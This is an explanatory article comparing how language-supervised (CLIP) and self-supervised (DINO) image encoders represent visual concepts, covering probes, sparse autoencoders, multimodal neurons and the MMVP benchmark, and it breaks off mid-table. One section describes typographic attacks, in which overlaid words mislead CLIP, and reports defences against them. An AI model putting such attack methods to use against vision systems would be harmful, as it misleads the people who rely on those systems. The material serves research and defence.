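# Visual concepts that language-supervised and self-supervised image encoders represent differently

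## How the two kinds of encoder are trained, and what it means for a concept to have a counterpart

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a vector, a list of numbers that other software can search, classify or feed to a language model. Researchers train most general-purpose encoders in one of two ways. A *language-supervised encoder* learns from pictures paired with captions. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021; SigLIP is a later variant with a different loss function. A *self-supervised encoder* learns from pictures without captions or class labels. The main examples are DINO (2021), DINOv2 (2023) and DINOv3 (2025), all from Meta's AI laboratory and its partners.

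The two kinds of encoder perform about equally well on ordinary object recognition. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on the frozen outputs of each of several encoders. The classifier chose the correct one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories for 86.5% of the validation pictures with the largest DINOv2 model, and for 86.2% with OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP.

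The two kinds of encoder can name objects equally well and still represent different things. An encoder can identify a dog correctly without retaining which way the dog faces. A concept in one encoder has a *counterpart* in another if some neuron or direction in the second responds to the same visual property. Whether a concept has a counterpart depends a good deal on what the training rewarded.

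### Patch tokens and the class token

Most of these encoders are vision transformers, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The network cuts a picture into small squares, typically 16 pixels on a side, so a 224 × 224 pixel picture gives 14 × 14 = 196 squares. A learned linear map turns each square's pixels into a vector, and the network adds a second learned vector that marks the square's position. It then puts one more vector, which belongs to no square, at the front of the sequence.

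All 197 vectors pass through a stack of attention layers, which update each vector with information from the others. The output is 196 *patch tokens*, one for each square, and one *class token*, which summarises the whole picture. The architecture builds in very little about two-dimensional layout. The position vectors initially contain no information about which squares are neighbours, so the network has to learn this from its training task.

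An *embedding* is the vector that an encoder outputs for a whole image. In a medium-sized DINO model, the embedding is the class token itself, which has 768 numbers. In CLIP, it is the class token after a linear projection.

### CLIP: picking the right caption out of a batch

For CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image–caption pairs from the web. One training step goes like this:

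1. Draw a batch of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs.
2. Run the pictures through the image encoder and the captions through a separate text encoder, and project both into one shared space.
3. Compute the *cosine similarity* $s_{ij}$ between every picture $i$ and every caption $j$. This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors: 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones.
4. Treat each picture as a multiple-choice question with all $N$ captions as options, and adjust both encoders to make the right option more probable.

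For picture $i$ the loss is

$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

and the full loss averages this with the mirror-image version, in which each caption has to find its picture. Training pulls the 32,768 matching pairs together and pushes about a billion mismatched pairs apart.

The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly a difference in cosine affects the weight a caption gets. Training adjusts $\tau$, but $1/\tau$ may not exceed 100. At that limit, a caption whose cosine with the picture is 0.05 lower than the right caption's gets about 1/148 of the right caption's weight. Two pictures with very similar embeddings may therefore still match different captions.

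This training rewards the encoder for representing anything in the picture that helps distinguish its caption from the others in the batch, usually the kind of object, the place or the named person. Printed words also help, because web captions often repeat them. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) reports that such captions teach CLIP to spot text.

Training presumably rarely requires the encoder to make fine distinctions between captions. Radford and colleagues gathered their pairs by searching for 500,000 words and names, drawn largely from Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. A random batch of 32,768 pairs therefore holds fewer than two pairs, on average, from any single query (32,768 × 20,000 / 400 million ≈ 1.6). A batch will contain more dogs than that, since a search for "park" also returns dogs, but a photograph of a dog will presumably seldom appear alongside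 a caption that differs from its own only in which way the dog faces.

Training doesn't reward the encoder for keeping details of that sort, such as facing direction, the exact number of windows or the distance to the wall behind, but the encoder may still keep them. The loss doesn't penalise it for doing so, and the only distortion that Radford and colleagues applied to the pictures was a random square crop, which doesn't change colour or left–right orientation. Oquab and colleagues argue that captions "only approximate the rich information in images" and that pixel-level detail may therefore not surface. This seems right about what training rewards, but it doesn't establish what any particular CLIP model has kept.

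The loss also touches only the class token. Patch tokens matter to it only through what they contribute to that one summary.

### DINO: agreeing across crops of one picture

DINO trains without captions and instead gets its training target from a second copy of the network. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) calls this method self-distillation. A *student* network learns to match the output of a *teacher* network with the same architecture. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's past weights.

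From each picture the procedure cuts two large crops, each covering more than about half of the area, and several small ones. It shifts the colours of each crop at random, blurs some and inverts bright tones in others. The teacher processes only the large crops and the student processes all of them. Each network converts its class token into a probability distribution over a long list of categories that nobody has defined (128,000 of them in DINOv2), and the student's loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

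$$L_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum_k p_t^{(k)} \log p_s^{(k)}$$

where $p_t$ comes from the teacher on one crop and $p_s$ from the student on a different crop of the same picture.

The network could satisfy this training objective trivially by outputting the same distribution for every picture. Caron and colleagues prevent this by centring and sharpening the teacher's output. Centring subtracts a running mean so that no single category can dominate, and sharpening keeps the distribution from becoming uniform.

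The loss thus rewards encoding whatever two crops of one picture share and other pictures don't, including the animal and its breed, but also fur texture, palette, lighting and drawing style. Captions play no part in selecting these features. The random distortions discourage encoding exact hue and sharpness, and since crops differ in framing, the loss does little to make the class token encode where something is in the picture.

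DINOv2 adds a task for the patch tokens, taken from an earlier method, iBOT. The procedure hides some squares of the image from the student but not from the teacher. The student then predicts the teacher's output for each hidden square, with a cross-entropy loss of the same form. This rewards patch tokens that encode what is at their own position, given everything around it. When Oquab and colleagues removed this loss, linear classification accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 85.8% to 85.3%, while the score for labelling every pixel of a scene on the ADE20k benchmark fell from 47.1 to 44.2.

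In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) separated the ingredients more thoroughly by retraining the same network on ImageNet and changing one at a time. They take the patch token at a marked point in one photograph, such as a bird's beak, and find the most similar patch token in a photograph of a different bird. Their main measure is how often this match lands close enough to the second bird's beak.

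| Training signal | Matching score (%) | Nearest-neighbour classification (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two large crops only | 31.2 | 72.4 |
| Plus eight small crops | 32.0 | 79.1 |
| Plus small crops and masked patches | 42.5 | 80.4 |
| Masked patches without the crop loss | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Crops from different pictures of one class | 7.3 | 31.0 |

In this experiment, the ability to match parts came from the two large crops, and the small crops mostly helped classification. The usual explanation, by contrast, gives the small crops much of the credit. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), for instance, describes them as encouraging semantically rich links between part and whole.

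The last row is loosely relevant to the comparison with CLIP. A shared category name links two different photographs in roughly the way a caption would, and here that link produced almost no part-level structure. However, Sunagad and colleagues did not train a CLIP model. They also used ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, while the released DINOv2 used 142 million, so the relative importance of the ingredients could well change at full scale.

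DINOv3 keeps both losses and increases the network's size to about 7 billion parameters. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) found in *DINOv3* that during long training runs, classification kept improving while the patch tokens lost local detail. Their remedy, *Gram anchoring*, compares the similarities between all pairs of patches in a picture with those produced by an earlier checkpoint, and penalises the student when they differ. The individual patch vectors can still change, as long as their similarities to one another stay the same.

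### Tools for asking what an encoder represents

Cosine similarity can also compare two pictures within one encoder, and comparing two encoders' similarity scores for the same pair is an easy way to find disagreements. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for pairs of pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. One question they wrote for such a pair was whether the dog faces left or right.

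A cosine reduces everything in the picture to one number. To test for a single property, researchers train a *linear probe*. They freeze the encoder, then fit a linear classifier or regressor that predicts the property from its outputs. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) did this with computer-generated scenes of two coloured shapes in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. For each shape, they trained a probe to predict which of eight colours it had from CLIP's image embedding. The probes were right 96% of the time on combinations of shape and colour absent from their training data, compared with 12% for guessing.

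The 12% baseline makes CLIP's result look somewhat better than it is. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained an encoder to register which colours appear in a scene but not which object has which colour, and probes on that encoder still reached 66%. That is the fairer baseline, and probes on CLIP score well above it.

Probes need someone to choose the property in advance. The opposite approach starts from the encoder's own *features*, a feature being a neuron or a direction whose activation researchers read as the presence of a visual concept. If one neuron is active on photographs with wheels and quiet on the rest, it is a candidate wheel feature. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which is the reason for using a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). This is a small network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_k$ from a large learned dictionary:

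$$x \approx b + \sum_k z_k d_k, \qquad z_k \ge 0, \text{ with most } z_k = 0$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the number of active directions small. The token for a wet red bus might be 0.8 of one direction, 0.5 of a second and 0.3 of a third. Someone who looks at the pictures that most activate each direction might then name the three directions "bus", "red" and "wet road". A text-aligned model can also supply names, but the SAE itself does not. An encoder can represent a concept that has no direction of its own in the SAE, so a concept's absence from the SAE's dictionary is weaker evidence that the encoder lacks it than a failed probe is.

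### Three ways to lack a counterpart

A concept is *not encoded* when an encoder's representation contains no information about it. The test is whether probes do no better than the appropriate baseline. A successful probe proves that the information is there, but a failed linear probe doesn't prove that it is absent, because a non-linear probe might succeed or the patch tokens might hold information that the class token has dropped. A finding that a concept is not encoded is therefore always relative to the probes that have been tried.

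A concept is *not read out* when a probe recovers it but the comparison with text does not use it. For example, when Koishigarina and colleagues gave CLIP one of their scenes of coloured shapes with two captions, one correct and one with the colours swapped, the correct caption had the higher cosine similarity only 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. Yet a probe recovered the colours from the same embeddings with 96% accuracy. Information can also be lost earlier, between the patch tokens and the embedding, so it matters which of the two a probe was trained on. Strictly, the term applies only to encoders paired with a text encoder, which DINOv2 lacks.

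In the third case, two encoders have *grouped differently*, meaning that both respond to something like the concept but disagree, in a regular way, about which pictures belong to it. A greengrocer and a botanist disagree like this when one shelves tomatoes with the vegetables and the other counts them as fruit. Probe accuracy alone can miss this kind of difference, so the test is to compare which pictures each encoder puts together. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million pictures and picked out pairs that only one model rated as similar. CLIP's pairs tended to share an object type or printed text, while DINO's tended to share colours and style. This is somewhat surprising, because DINO's training scrambles colours. A plausible reason is that the scrambling has a weaker effect than training on captions, which leads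 CLIP to group red and blue cars together because both are called "car".

These distinctions matter when researchers name an encoder's features. They can name CLIP's features directly, because CLIP embeds text and images in the same space. A self-supervised encoder has no text to draw on, so they borrow names from CLIP through *label transfer*, which roughly means fitting a map between the two encoders' spaces and carrying labels across. A label can transfer only if the CLIP feature it names has a counterpart in the self-supervised encoder, and self-supervised features with no counterpart in CLIP can't be named this way.

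Such a map returns an answer whether or not the concept has a counterpart. Suppose a self-supervised encoder has no direction for the printed word "stop". The map will still assign the label to something, perhaps red octagons, and the label will look correct on most street photographs. In the other direction, a feature for surfaces that slope away from the camera might be given the name "roof" by CLIP. If CLIP encodes the slope but doesn't read it out, a better map could fix the name. If the two encoders group images differently, the label will be right for typical pictures but wrong near the boundary of the group, where a quick check is most likely to miss the error.

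## CLIP neurons that respond to a thing and to its written name

Some neurons in CLIP respond both to a thing and to its written name. A model trained without captions might well lack such neurons, because a spider looks nothing like the word "spider". Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described these neurons in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*.

A *multimodal neuron* in CLIP responds to a concept in photographs, in drawings and as written text. These neurons are in the image encoder, which receives only pixels, so they can respond to the word "spider" only when it appears in the image. The name comes from neuroscience. In 2005 Quiroga and colleagues reported single cells in the human brain that responded to one particular person, such as the actress Halle Berry, whether the patient saw a photograph, a drawing or the written name.

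### Finding out what a neuron responds to

Goh and colleagues examined four CLIP models and concentrated on a mid-sized one, RN50x4. Its image encoder is a ResNet, an older design than the vision transformer, which slides small learned filters across the picture and has no patch tokens or class token. The team looked at the last of these filter layers and used three methods:

- *Feature visualisation* starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes the pixels in whichever direction raises the neuron's activation. The result is a synthetic picture that activates the neuron strongly.
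- *Dataset examples* are the real pictures in a large collection that activate the neuron most.
- To test for text, the team rendered English words as images and looked for the ones that activated the neuron most.

All three methods show only what activates a neuron most strongly, and the neuron may respond to other things more weakly. To check this for a neuron that responds to Donald Trump, the team hand-labelled about 650 pictures that activated it to different degrees. More than 90% of the pictures with an activation above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. Photographs of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, produced weaker activations.

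The team also classified a sample of 50 neurons from the layer and judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% responded to several unrelated things that the team could still recognise, and 6% made no sense to them. The 76% includes every neuron with a recognisable theme, whether or not it responds to text, so it isn't an estimate of how common multimodal neurons are.

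### Neuron families and the Spider-Man neuron

The team sorted neurons into families by hand. Person neurons respond to a particular public figure or character. Region neurons respond to content from one part of the world, from a city to a hemisphere in size. Emotion neurons respond to facial expressions, body language and words. One is active for smiles and the word "joy", and another for surprise and "OMG!". Other families cover religions, brands, holidays, art styles and colours. A yellow neuron responds to the colour and to the printed words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

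The best-known example is neuron 244 of RN50x4, the Spider-Man neuron. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of the character, spider-themed icons and the printed word "spider". It also responds to heroes and villains from half a century of Spider-Man comics and films. Goh and colleagues contrast it with neuron 483 of InceptionV1, an earlier image classifier trained on category labels, which responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. The comparison covers two hand-picked neurons, and Goh and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models may contain undiscovered multimodal neurons.

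Goh and colleagues attribute these neurons to CLIP's training on captions. Networks that process text generally learn to represent topics, so training an image encoder to match a text encoder's vectors would favor visual versions of the same topics. The team also examined an earlier version of CLIP that learned by predicting captions word by word instead of picking the right caption out of a batch. Its features "seem pretty similar", which suggests that the captions matter more than the loss function.

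CLIP also recognises many things that have no neuron of their own. It uses combinations of neurons to represent most of the people it can recognise. According to OpenAI's announcement of the findings, CLIP could often recognise San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood, in the team's personal photographs, but the team failed to find a San Francisco neuron. Some neurons respond to spelling and have little to do with meaning. One responds to "-ing", and its activation depends roughly on how many letters would have to change to turn a string into "-ing".

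### When a written word outweighs the object

CLIP can classify a picture by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of several captions, one for each possible answer. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because it needs no further training on the categories. If a word activates the same neurons as the object it names, writing the word on a different object should change the answer.

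Goh and colleagues demonstrated what they call a *typographic attack* by overlaying the word "iPod" eight times on a photograph of a meerkat. The model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The team also taped a piece of paper labeled "iPod" to an apple. Gizmodo reported that the model classified the apple as an iPod, and with more confidence than it had shown without the paper. OpenAI connects another such attack to neuron 1330, which responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". The team could make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating this neuron.

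These striking examples are single pictures. They can also exaggerate how far the embedding has moved, because CLIP's low temperature turns a small difference in cosine similarity into a large difference in probability.

Later work measured the effect on larger sets. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, collected 180 photographs of 20 objects bearing the wrong written labels, and CLIP identified the object in only 49.4% of them. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, overlaid a wrong category name at a random position on each picture in ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. They tested five OpenCLIP models, listed here from smallest to largest:

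| Model | Original picture (% correct) | Wrong word overlaid | Overlaid word blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4 | 46.9 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 79.8 | 51.9 | 75.1 |
| ViT-H | 83.7 | 54.1 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 83.2 | 46.7 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1 | 61.9 | 80.8 |

The word lowered the models' accuracy by 23 to 37 percentage points. Most of this loss depends on the letters being legible, rather than on their covering the object. As a control, the last column gives accuracy after a text detector found the words and software blurred them. The object stayed covered, but accuracy came back to within six points of its original level.

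The attack is limited evidence about individual neurons because it shows only that the letters and the object both affect the final comparison with the captions. They could act through shared neurons, as the piggy-bank example suggests, or through separate neurons whose effects only combine in the embedding. The result also depends on the list of answers, since CLIP can't choose "iPod" unless it is one of the options. Web captions often repeat printed words, so "iPod" isn't an absurd caption for a picture of an apple with "iPod" written on it.

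### Separating written words from depicted things

Materzyńska and colleagues tested how closely CLIP connects a thing with its written name. They first used only the image encoder, a vision transformer. They rendered category names as pictures and matched each photograph to the word picture with the closest embedding. A photograph of a playground, for example, should match a picture of the word "playground". The match was correct for 15.6% of photographs among 365 kinds of place and for 10.6% among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, compared with about 0.3% and 0.1% for guessing. The image encoder therefore places things near their written names, although matching photographs to ordinary captions with the text encoder works much better, at 39.5% and 63.4%.

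A second test used random strings of three to eight letters. Shown a picture of one, CLIP picked the right string out of 20,000 61.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for real words. The strings mean nothing and most likely never occurred in the training pictures, so CLIP must encode letters at least partly independently of what words mean.

The team then looked for the directions in CLIP's embedding that carry spelling. They multiplied the embeddings of pictures and of texts by a matrix $W$, which maps 512 numbers to a smaller set. The training material combined five items: an ImageNet photograph, its category name, a string of letters, a picture of that string, and the photograph with the string overlaid. They trained two versions of $W$. The "learn to spell" version pulls together items that share the string and pushes apart items that share only the depicted object. The "forget to spell"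 version does the opposite. Both include the penalty

$$\mathcal{R}(W) = \lVert I - WW^{\top} \rVert$$

which keeps the rows of $W$ close to perpendicular and of length 1. This largely restricts $W$ to selecting directions that the embedding already has, without stretching them. The restriction turned out to be important: without it, the "forget to spell" version named only 12.9% of ordinary photographs correctly.

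| Version | Photograph: object named (%) | Photograph with overlaid string: object named (%) | Picture of nonsense string: string found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP (512 numbers) | 56.7 | 33.0 | 61.9 |
| "Learn to spell" (64 numbers) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 88.2 |
| "Forget to spell" (256 numbers) | 50.4 | 40.6 | 0.1 |

Spelling and object identity separate quite cleanly in the embedding. Sixty-four numbers match letters better than the full embedding and contain almost no information that helps to name the object. On the 180 photographs of labelled objects, "forget to spell" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%, even though Materzyńska and colleagues had trained it only on computer-rendered text. So for many of these photographs, the original embedding encoded the object, but comparing that embedding with text did not identify it.

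This also helps to explain the attack. Suppose that $u$ is a picture's embedding and $v$ a caption's, and that each splits into a spelling part and a perpendicular remainder. The dot product, which is the cosine when both vectors have length 1, is then

$$u \cdot v = u_{\text{spell}} \cdot v_{\text{spell}} + u_{\text{rest}} \cdot v_{\text{rest}}$$

CLIP can give the caption "iPod" a high score because its letters match those on the paper label, even if the apple contributes nothing to the match. A typographic attack can therefore work even if CLIP encodes written words and depicted objects separately, with no neuron that responds to both.

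Shared neurons may still exist, because the projections act on the final embedding, and a neuron earlier in the network can mix what later layers separate. "Forget to spell" also loses six points of accuracy on ordinary photographs, and an overlaid string still lowers its accuracy by about ten. When the team used the projection to steer an image generator, letters from the prompt still appeared in some of the pictures. Repeating the playground test after removing the spelling directions would be informative. If photographs still matched pictures of their names, the embedding would have to contain a shared meaning as well as shared letters.

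### The attention heads that carry text

In a vision transformer, information about written words reaches the class token through the attention layers. Each layer has several *heads*, and each head has its own weights that set how much the class token takes from each patch token. Hufe and colleagues trained linear probes on the class token after every layer to predict either the object in the image or the word overlaid on it. Accuracy for the object improved gradually through the network. Accuracy for the word stayed low at first, then rose sharply in the second half and exceeded 99% at the last layer in all the models.

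To find the heads responsible, the team placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to patches went to that strip. They ranked the heads by this score and switched them off one by one, keeping a head off only if this made the model more accurate on pictures with misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had fallen by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row brought no improvement. This selected 4.5% to 10.1% of all heads, for instance 8 of the 144 in ViT-B.

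Turning these heads off raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 images with misleading words by 17 to 22 points and changed accuracy on the original images by less than one point. Recognition of printed words fell by 8 to 30 points. The heads therefore help carry text information, but other parts of the model apparently do too, since the largest model still identified 54% of the printed words on the easier version of the word test. Hufe and colleagues also intervened only on the class token, so the patch tokens still contain the text and could mislead a multimodal language model that takes them as input.

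A score based on attention shows where a head gets its information but not what it does with it. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) examined the features by training a variant of the sparse autoencoder with a separate dictionary for each head in the last fifth of the layers. In some heads, most features respond to a kind of object, such as mallards or film cameras. In others, most features respond to pictures that have little in common except printed text. For example, one feature responds to pictures containing the similar strings "Tamron" and "Tabor".

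The team used two measures to tell these heads apart. The first is the average cosine similarity, in CLIP's embedding, between the pictures that activate a feature. This is low for text features. The second is how much a feature's activation depends on the patches that contain text. The two measures mostly agree about which heads carry text, which is reassuring because the first measure relies on CLIP's embedding, and that embedding is itself sensitive to words.

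The team stopped the class token from taking information from the patches through the heads that scored low on similarity. This raised average accuracy over five models on Materzyńska's 180 photographs from 45.6% to 82.4%, and lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures by one point. Hufe and colleagues' selection of heads had reached 70.7% on the same photographs. Some heads fell between the two groups, and the team left them unclassified.

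This seems to conflict with the Spider-Man neuron, because the text features in these heads respond to letters and not to what the letters name. The heads may add information about the letters to the class token, which later stages then connect with meanings. The difference could also come from the architecture, since the Spider-Man neuron is in a ResNet and the heads are in vision transformers. Neither the head studies nor the work on multimodal neurons settles this.

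### Swimming pools and billiard tables

A word can connect two concepts even when no text appears in the picture. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, trained SAEs on CLIP embeddings of web pictures and arranged the features in a hierarchy based on how often one feature is active when another is. In one hierarchy, a general feature they call "pool" has more specific features below it for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. They attribute this grouping to the shared word, which they think brings visually different things together in CLIP's embedding.

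This is a plausible explanation, but it rests on one example. Swimming pools and billiard tables also look somewhat alike, since both are often flat, brightly coloured rectangles with a raised edge. Visual similarity explains the fishing ponds less well. Grandien and colleagues also trained SAEs on DINOv2, and their scores for the quality of the hierarchies showed similar trends for both encoders. But those scores measure how well the features fit together as a hierarchy, and a hierarchy without the "pool" group could score just as well. A better test would compare how similar the representations of pools and billiard tables are in DINOv2 and in CLIP, relative to those of other flat coloured rectangles.

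By contrast, another hierarchy in the same paper groups angels with birds, probably because both have wings and feathers. Captions would not normally call an angel a bird, but an encoder could learn the resemblance from pictures alone.

### Are these visual concepts?

The Spider-Man neuron could reasonably be called a visual feature. Its only input is a picture, and it responds to the same character in photographs and in drawings with very different colours and textures. Printed words are also visual input. The human cells that Quiroga and colleagues recorded respond to Halle Berry's name as well as her face, and people still consider them part of how we recognise her.

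On the other reading, the neuron represents a topic and responds to pictures that belong to it. A spider, Spider-Man and the printed word "spider" have no shape or colour in common, but they are connected by how people use the word. Goh and colleagues lean towards this view and describe the neurons as something like a visual version of the topic features in language models. It also fits the Trump neuron's response, which declines gradually from Trump himself to his associates, who don't look like him.

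The second reading seems better for the feature as a whole, although many of its parts are visual in the ordinary sense. The results with "forget to spell" support this, because CLIP can still name most of the same objects after the spelling directions are removed. "Pool" is harder to break up this way, because swimming and billiards are both things an image can depict, and removing the spelling directions wouldn't separate them even though only the word connects them.

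Such connections could come from photographs as well as captions. Materzyńska and colleagues point out that text on products and signs often appears next to the thing it names. One crop of a photograph might show a tin of peas and another the word "peas" on its label, so DINO's training could in principle connect the two, if the model detects printed words at all. This training is much less likely to connect billiard tables with swimming pools, because they seldom appear in the same photograph.

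One CLIP label may therefore need to be transferred to several features in a self-supervised encoder. The encoder might have one feature for spiders and another for the red and blue costume, but none that responds to both. If the images used to fit the mapping come mostly from films, the mapping will probably assign "Spider-Man" to the costume feature and give the spider feature another label or none. Similarly, it might assign "pool" to a feature for bright blue water, which would leave out billiard tables.

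## Image pairs that CLIP confuses and DINOv2 separates

CLIP can give nearly the same embedding to two images that look clearly different. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues searched for such images automatically, using DINOv2 embeddings to check whether two images look different. A *CLIP-blind pair* is two visibly different images with nearly the same CLIP embedding and clearly different DINOv2 embeddings.

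### From two dogs to a score

The team took pictures from ImageNet and from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of attractive web images. They embedded each picture with the ViT-L/14 versions of CLIP and DINOv2, and kept a pair if

$$\cos(u_1, u_2) > 0.95 \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(v_1, v_2) < 0.6$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the CLIP embeddings of the two pictures and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the DINOv2 embeddings. This means that the CLIP vectors are less than about 18° apart and the DINOv2 vectors more than about 53° apart. The reasoning is that if two plainly different pictures have almost the same embedding, the embedding must be ambiguous about at least one of them.

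One pair shows a dog facing left and a dog facing right. The two pictures have similar CLIP embeddings but dissimilar DINOv2 embeddings. A researcher compared the pictures, noticed the difference in direction and wrote the question "Is the dog facing left or right?" A multimodal language model, which is a language model that receives the outputs of an image encoder as input, answers this question about each picture in a separate conversation. It gets credit for the pair only if both answers are correct.

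*Pair accuracy* is the share of pairs for which a model answers correctly on both images, and random guessing gives 25%. A model that can't tell the dogs apart will often score lower, because it tends to give the same answer for both images. If it answers "left" both times, it gets half of the questions right and none of the pairs.

The team wrote 300 questions about 150 pairs and called the benchmark MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns). Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly on average. Each wrong answer makes at most one pair wrong, so their accuracy on pairs was at least 91.4%. OpenAI's GPT-4V reached 38.7% in late 2023. Google's Gemini also scored above 25%, while LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and Google's Bard scored below it.

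Tong and colleagues tested whether the question format caused the errors. GPT-4V scored 40.3% when the order of the two options was swapped and 37.3% when the options were labelled with numbers instead of letters. They attribute the errors to the vision encoder. The checks rule out a simple preference for option (a), but the language model could still be ignoring a detail that the encoder supplied. In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) traced one MMVP failure to the language model ignoring such a detail and another to misleading CLIP features.

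### Nine patterns, and CLIP's score on each

To find out what the pairs have in common, the team gave GPT-4 the questions and answer options, but not the images, and asked which general patterns the embedding model struggles with. GPT-4 listed the nine patterns in the table below.

Tong and colleagues then built a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, which tests CLIP models without a language model. They turned some of the questions into short descriptions and added a few new ones, so that each pattern had 15 pairs of pictures. A model scores on a pair only if it chooses the right picture for both descriptions, so each pair is worth 6.7 percentage points of a pattern's score.

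The team tested ten CLIP models. For each pattern, the table gives scores for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the model with the best average (DFN ViT-H/14, whose developers filtered its training data with another network), and the model that did best on that pattern.

| Pattern | What the questions ask about | OpenAI ViT-L/14 (%) | DFN ViT-H/14 (%) | Best of ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | Which way a dog or a bus faces | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
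| Presence of specific features | Whether some element is in the picture | 13.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| State and condition | Whether a flag is blowing or the ground is wet | 20.0 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Quantity and count | How many objects there are | 20.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| Position and relation | Where things are relative to each other | 13.3 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| Colour and appearance | What colour something is | 53.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
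| Structure | An object's physical features | 20.0 | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Text | Words or symbols in the picture | 6.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| Viewpoint | Where the camera was | 13.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Average | | 19.3 | 39.3 | |

Larger networks and more training data seem to help with viewpoint, although Tong and colleagues conclude that they help only with colour and state. The number of correct viewpoint pairs rose from two to eight in the DFN model and in both versions of SigLIP, a larger gain than colour's rise from eight to ten. Size also explains less than the training recipe does. The largest model, with 5 billion parameters, averaged 33.3%, while a SigLIP model with 0.9 billion averaged 37.8%. Higher image resolution raised the average by less than a point for OpenAI's model and lowered it for SigLIP and DFN. No model scored above 40% on orientation, presence, counting, position or text.

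Each pattern has only 15 pairs, so most of the individual scores are very uncertain. Someone guessing would get between one and seven pairs right (6.7% to 46.7%) about 97% of the time. Only the colour score falls outside this range for OpenAI's model, and only the state, colour and viewpoint scores do for DFN's. The averages are more reliable because they are based on 135 pairs.

The comparison between models is also somewhat biased against OpenAI's ViT-L/14, because the pairs were chosen for having nearly identical embeddings in that model. Other CLIP models make partly different mistakes, so they would probably do better on these pairs even if they were no better in general.

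A similarity of 0.95 doesn't by itself prevent a model from choosing correctly. For a description with embedding $t$, the model prefers the first picture when

$$(u_1 - u_2) \cdot t > 0$$

so the outcome depends on the direction of the difference between the pictures and not on its size. The model gets the pair right only if this expression is positive for the first description and negative for the second. If the text encoder gives "a dog facing left" and "a dog facing right" almost the same embedding, both descriptions will usually select the same picture, and the model will fail. A low score may therefore come from the text encoder as well as the image encoder.

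### Do multimodal models inherit CLIP's mistakes?

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP both take their visual input from CLIP. If CLIP's mistakes carry over, both models should do badly on the same patterns as CLIP. Tong and colleagues found that the models' performance across the nine patterns correlated with CLIP's, with coefficients of 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP.

This is only moderate evidence that CLIP is the cause. Bard's correlation was 0.79 and Gemini's 0.72, although Tong and colleagues identified only the two open models as explicitly using CLIP. They take Bard's correlation as a sign that CLIP's limitations affect closed models too, but a simpler possibility is that some patterns are harder for any model. Also, with only nine data points, a correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

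### Mixing CLIP and DINOv2 features

A more direct test is to change the encoder and see whether the answers improve. LLaVA passes CLIP's patch tokens through an *adapter*, a small network that converts them into vectors the language model can use. Tong and colleagues replaced each CLIP patch token $c_i$ with a weighted sum of that token and DINOv2's token $d_i$,

$$m_i = \alpha c_i + (1-\alpha) d_i$$

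and trained LLaVA with each mixture in the usual way. They measured pair accuracy on MMVP and, on a separate LLaVA benchmark, how well the model followed instructions.

| Share of DINOv2, $1-\alpha$ (%) | MMVP pair accuracy (%) | Instruction following (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 81.8 |
| 25 | 7.9 | 79.4 |
| 50 | 12.0 | 78.6 |
| 62.5 | 15.0 | 76.4 |
| 75 | 18.7 | 75.8 |
| 87.5 | 16.5 | 69.3 |
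| 100 | 13.4 | 68.5 |

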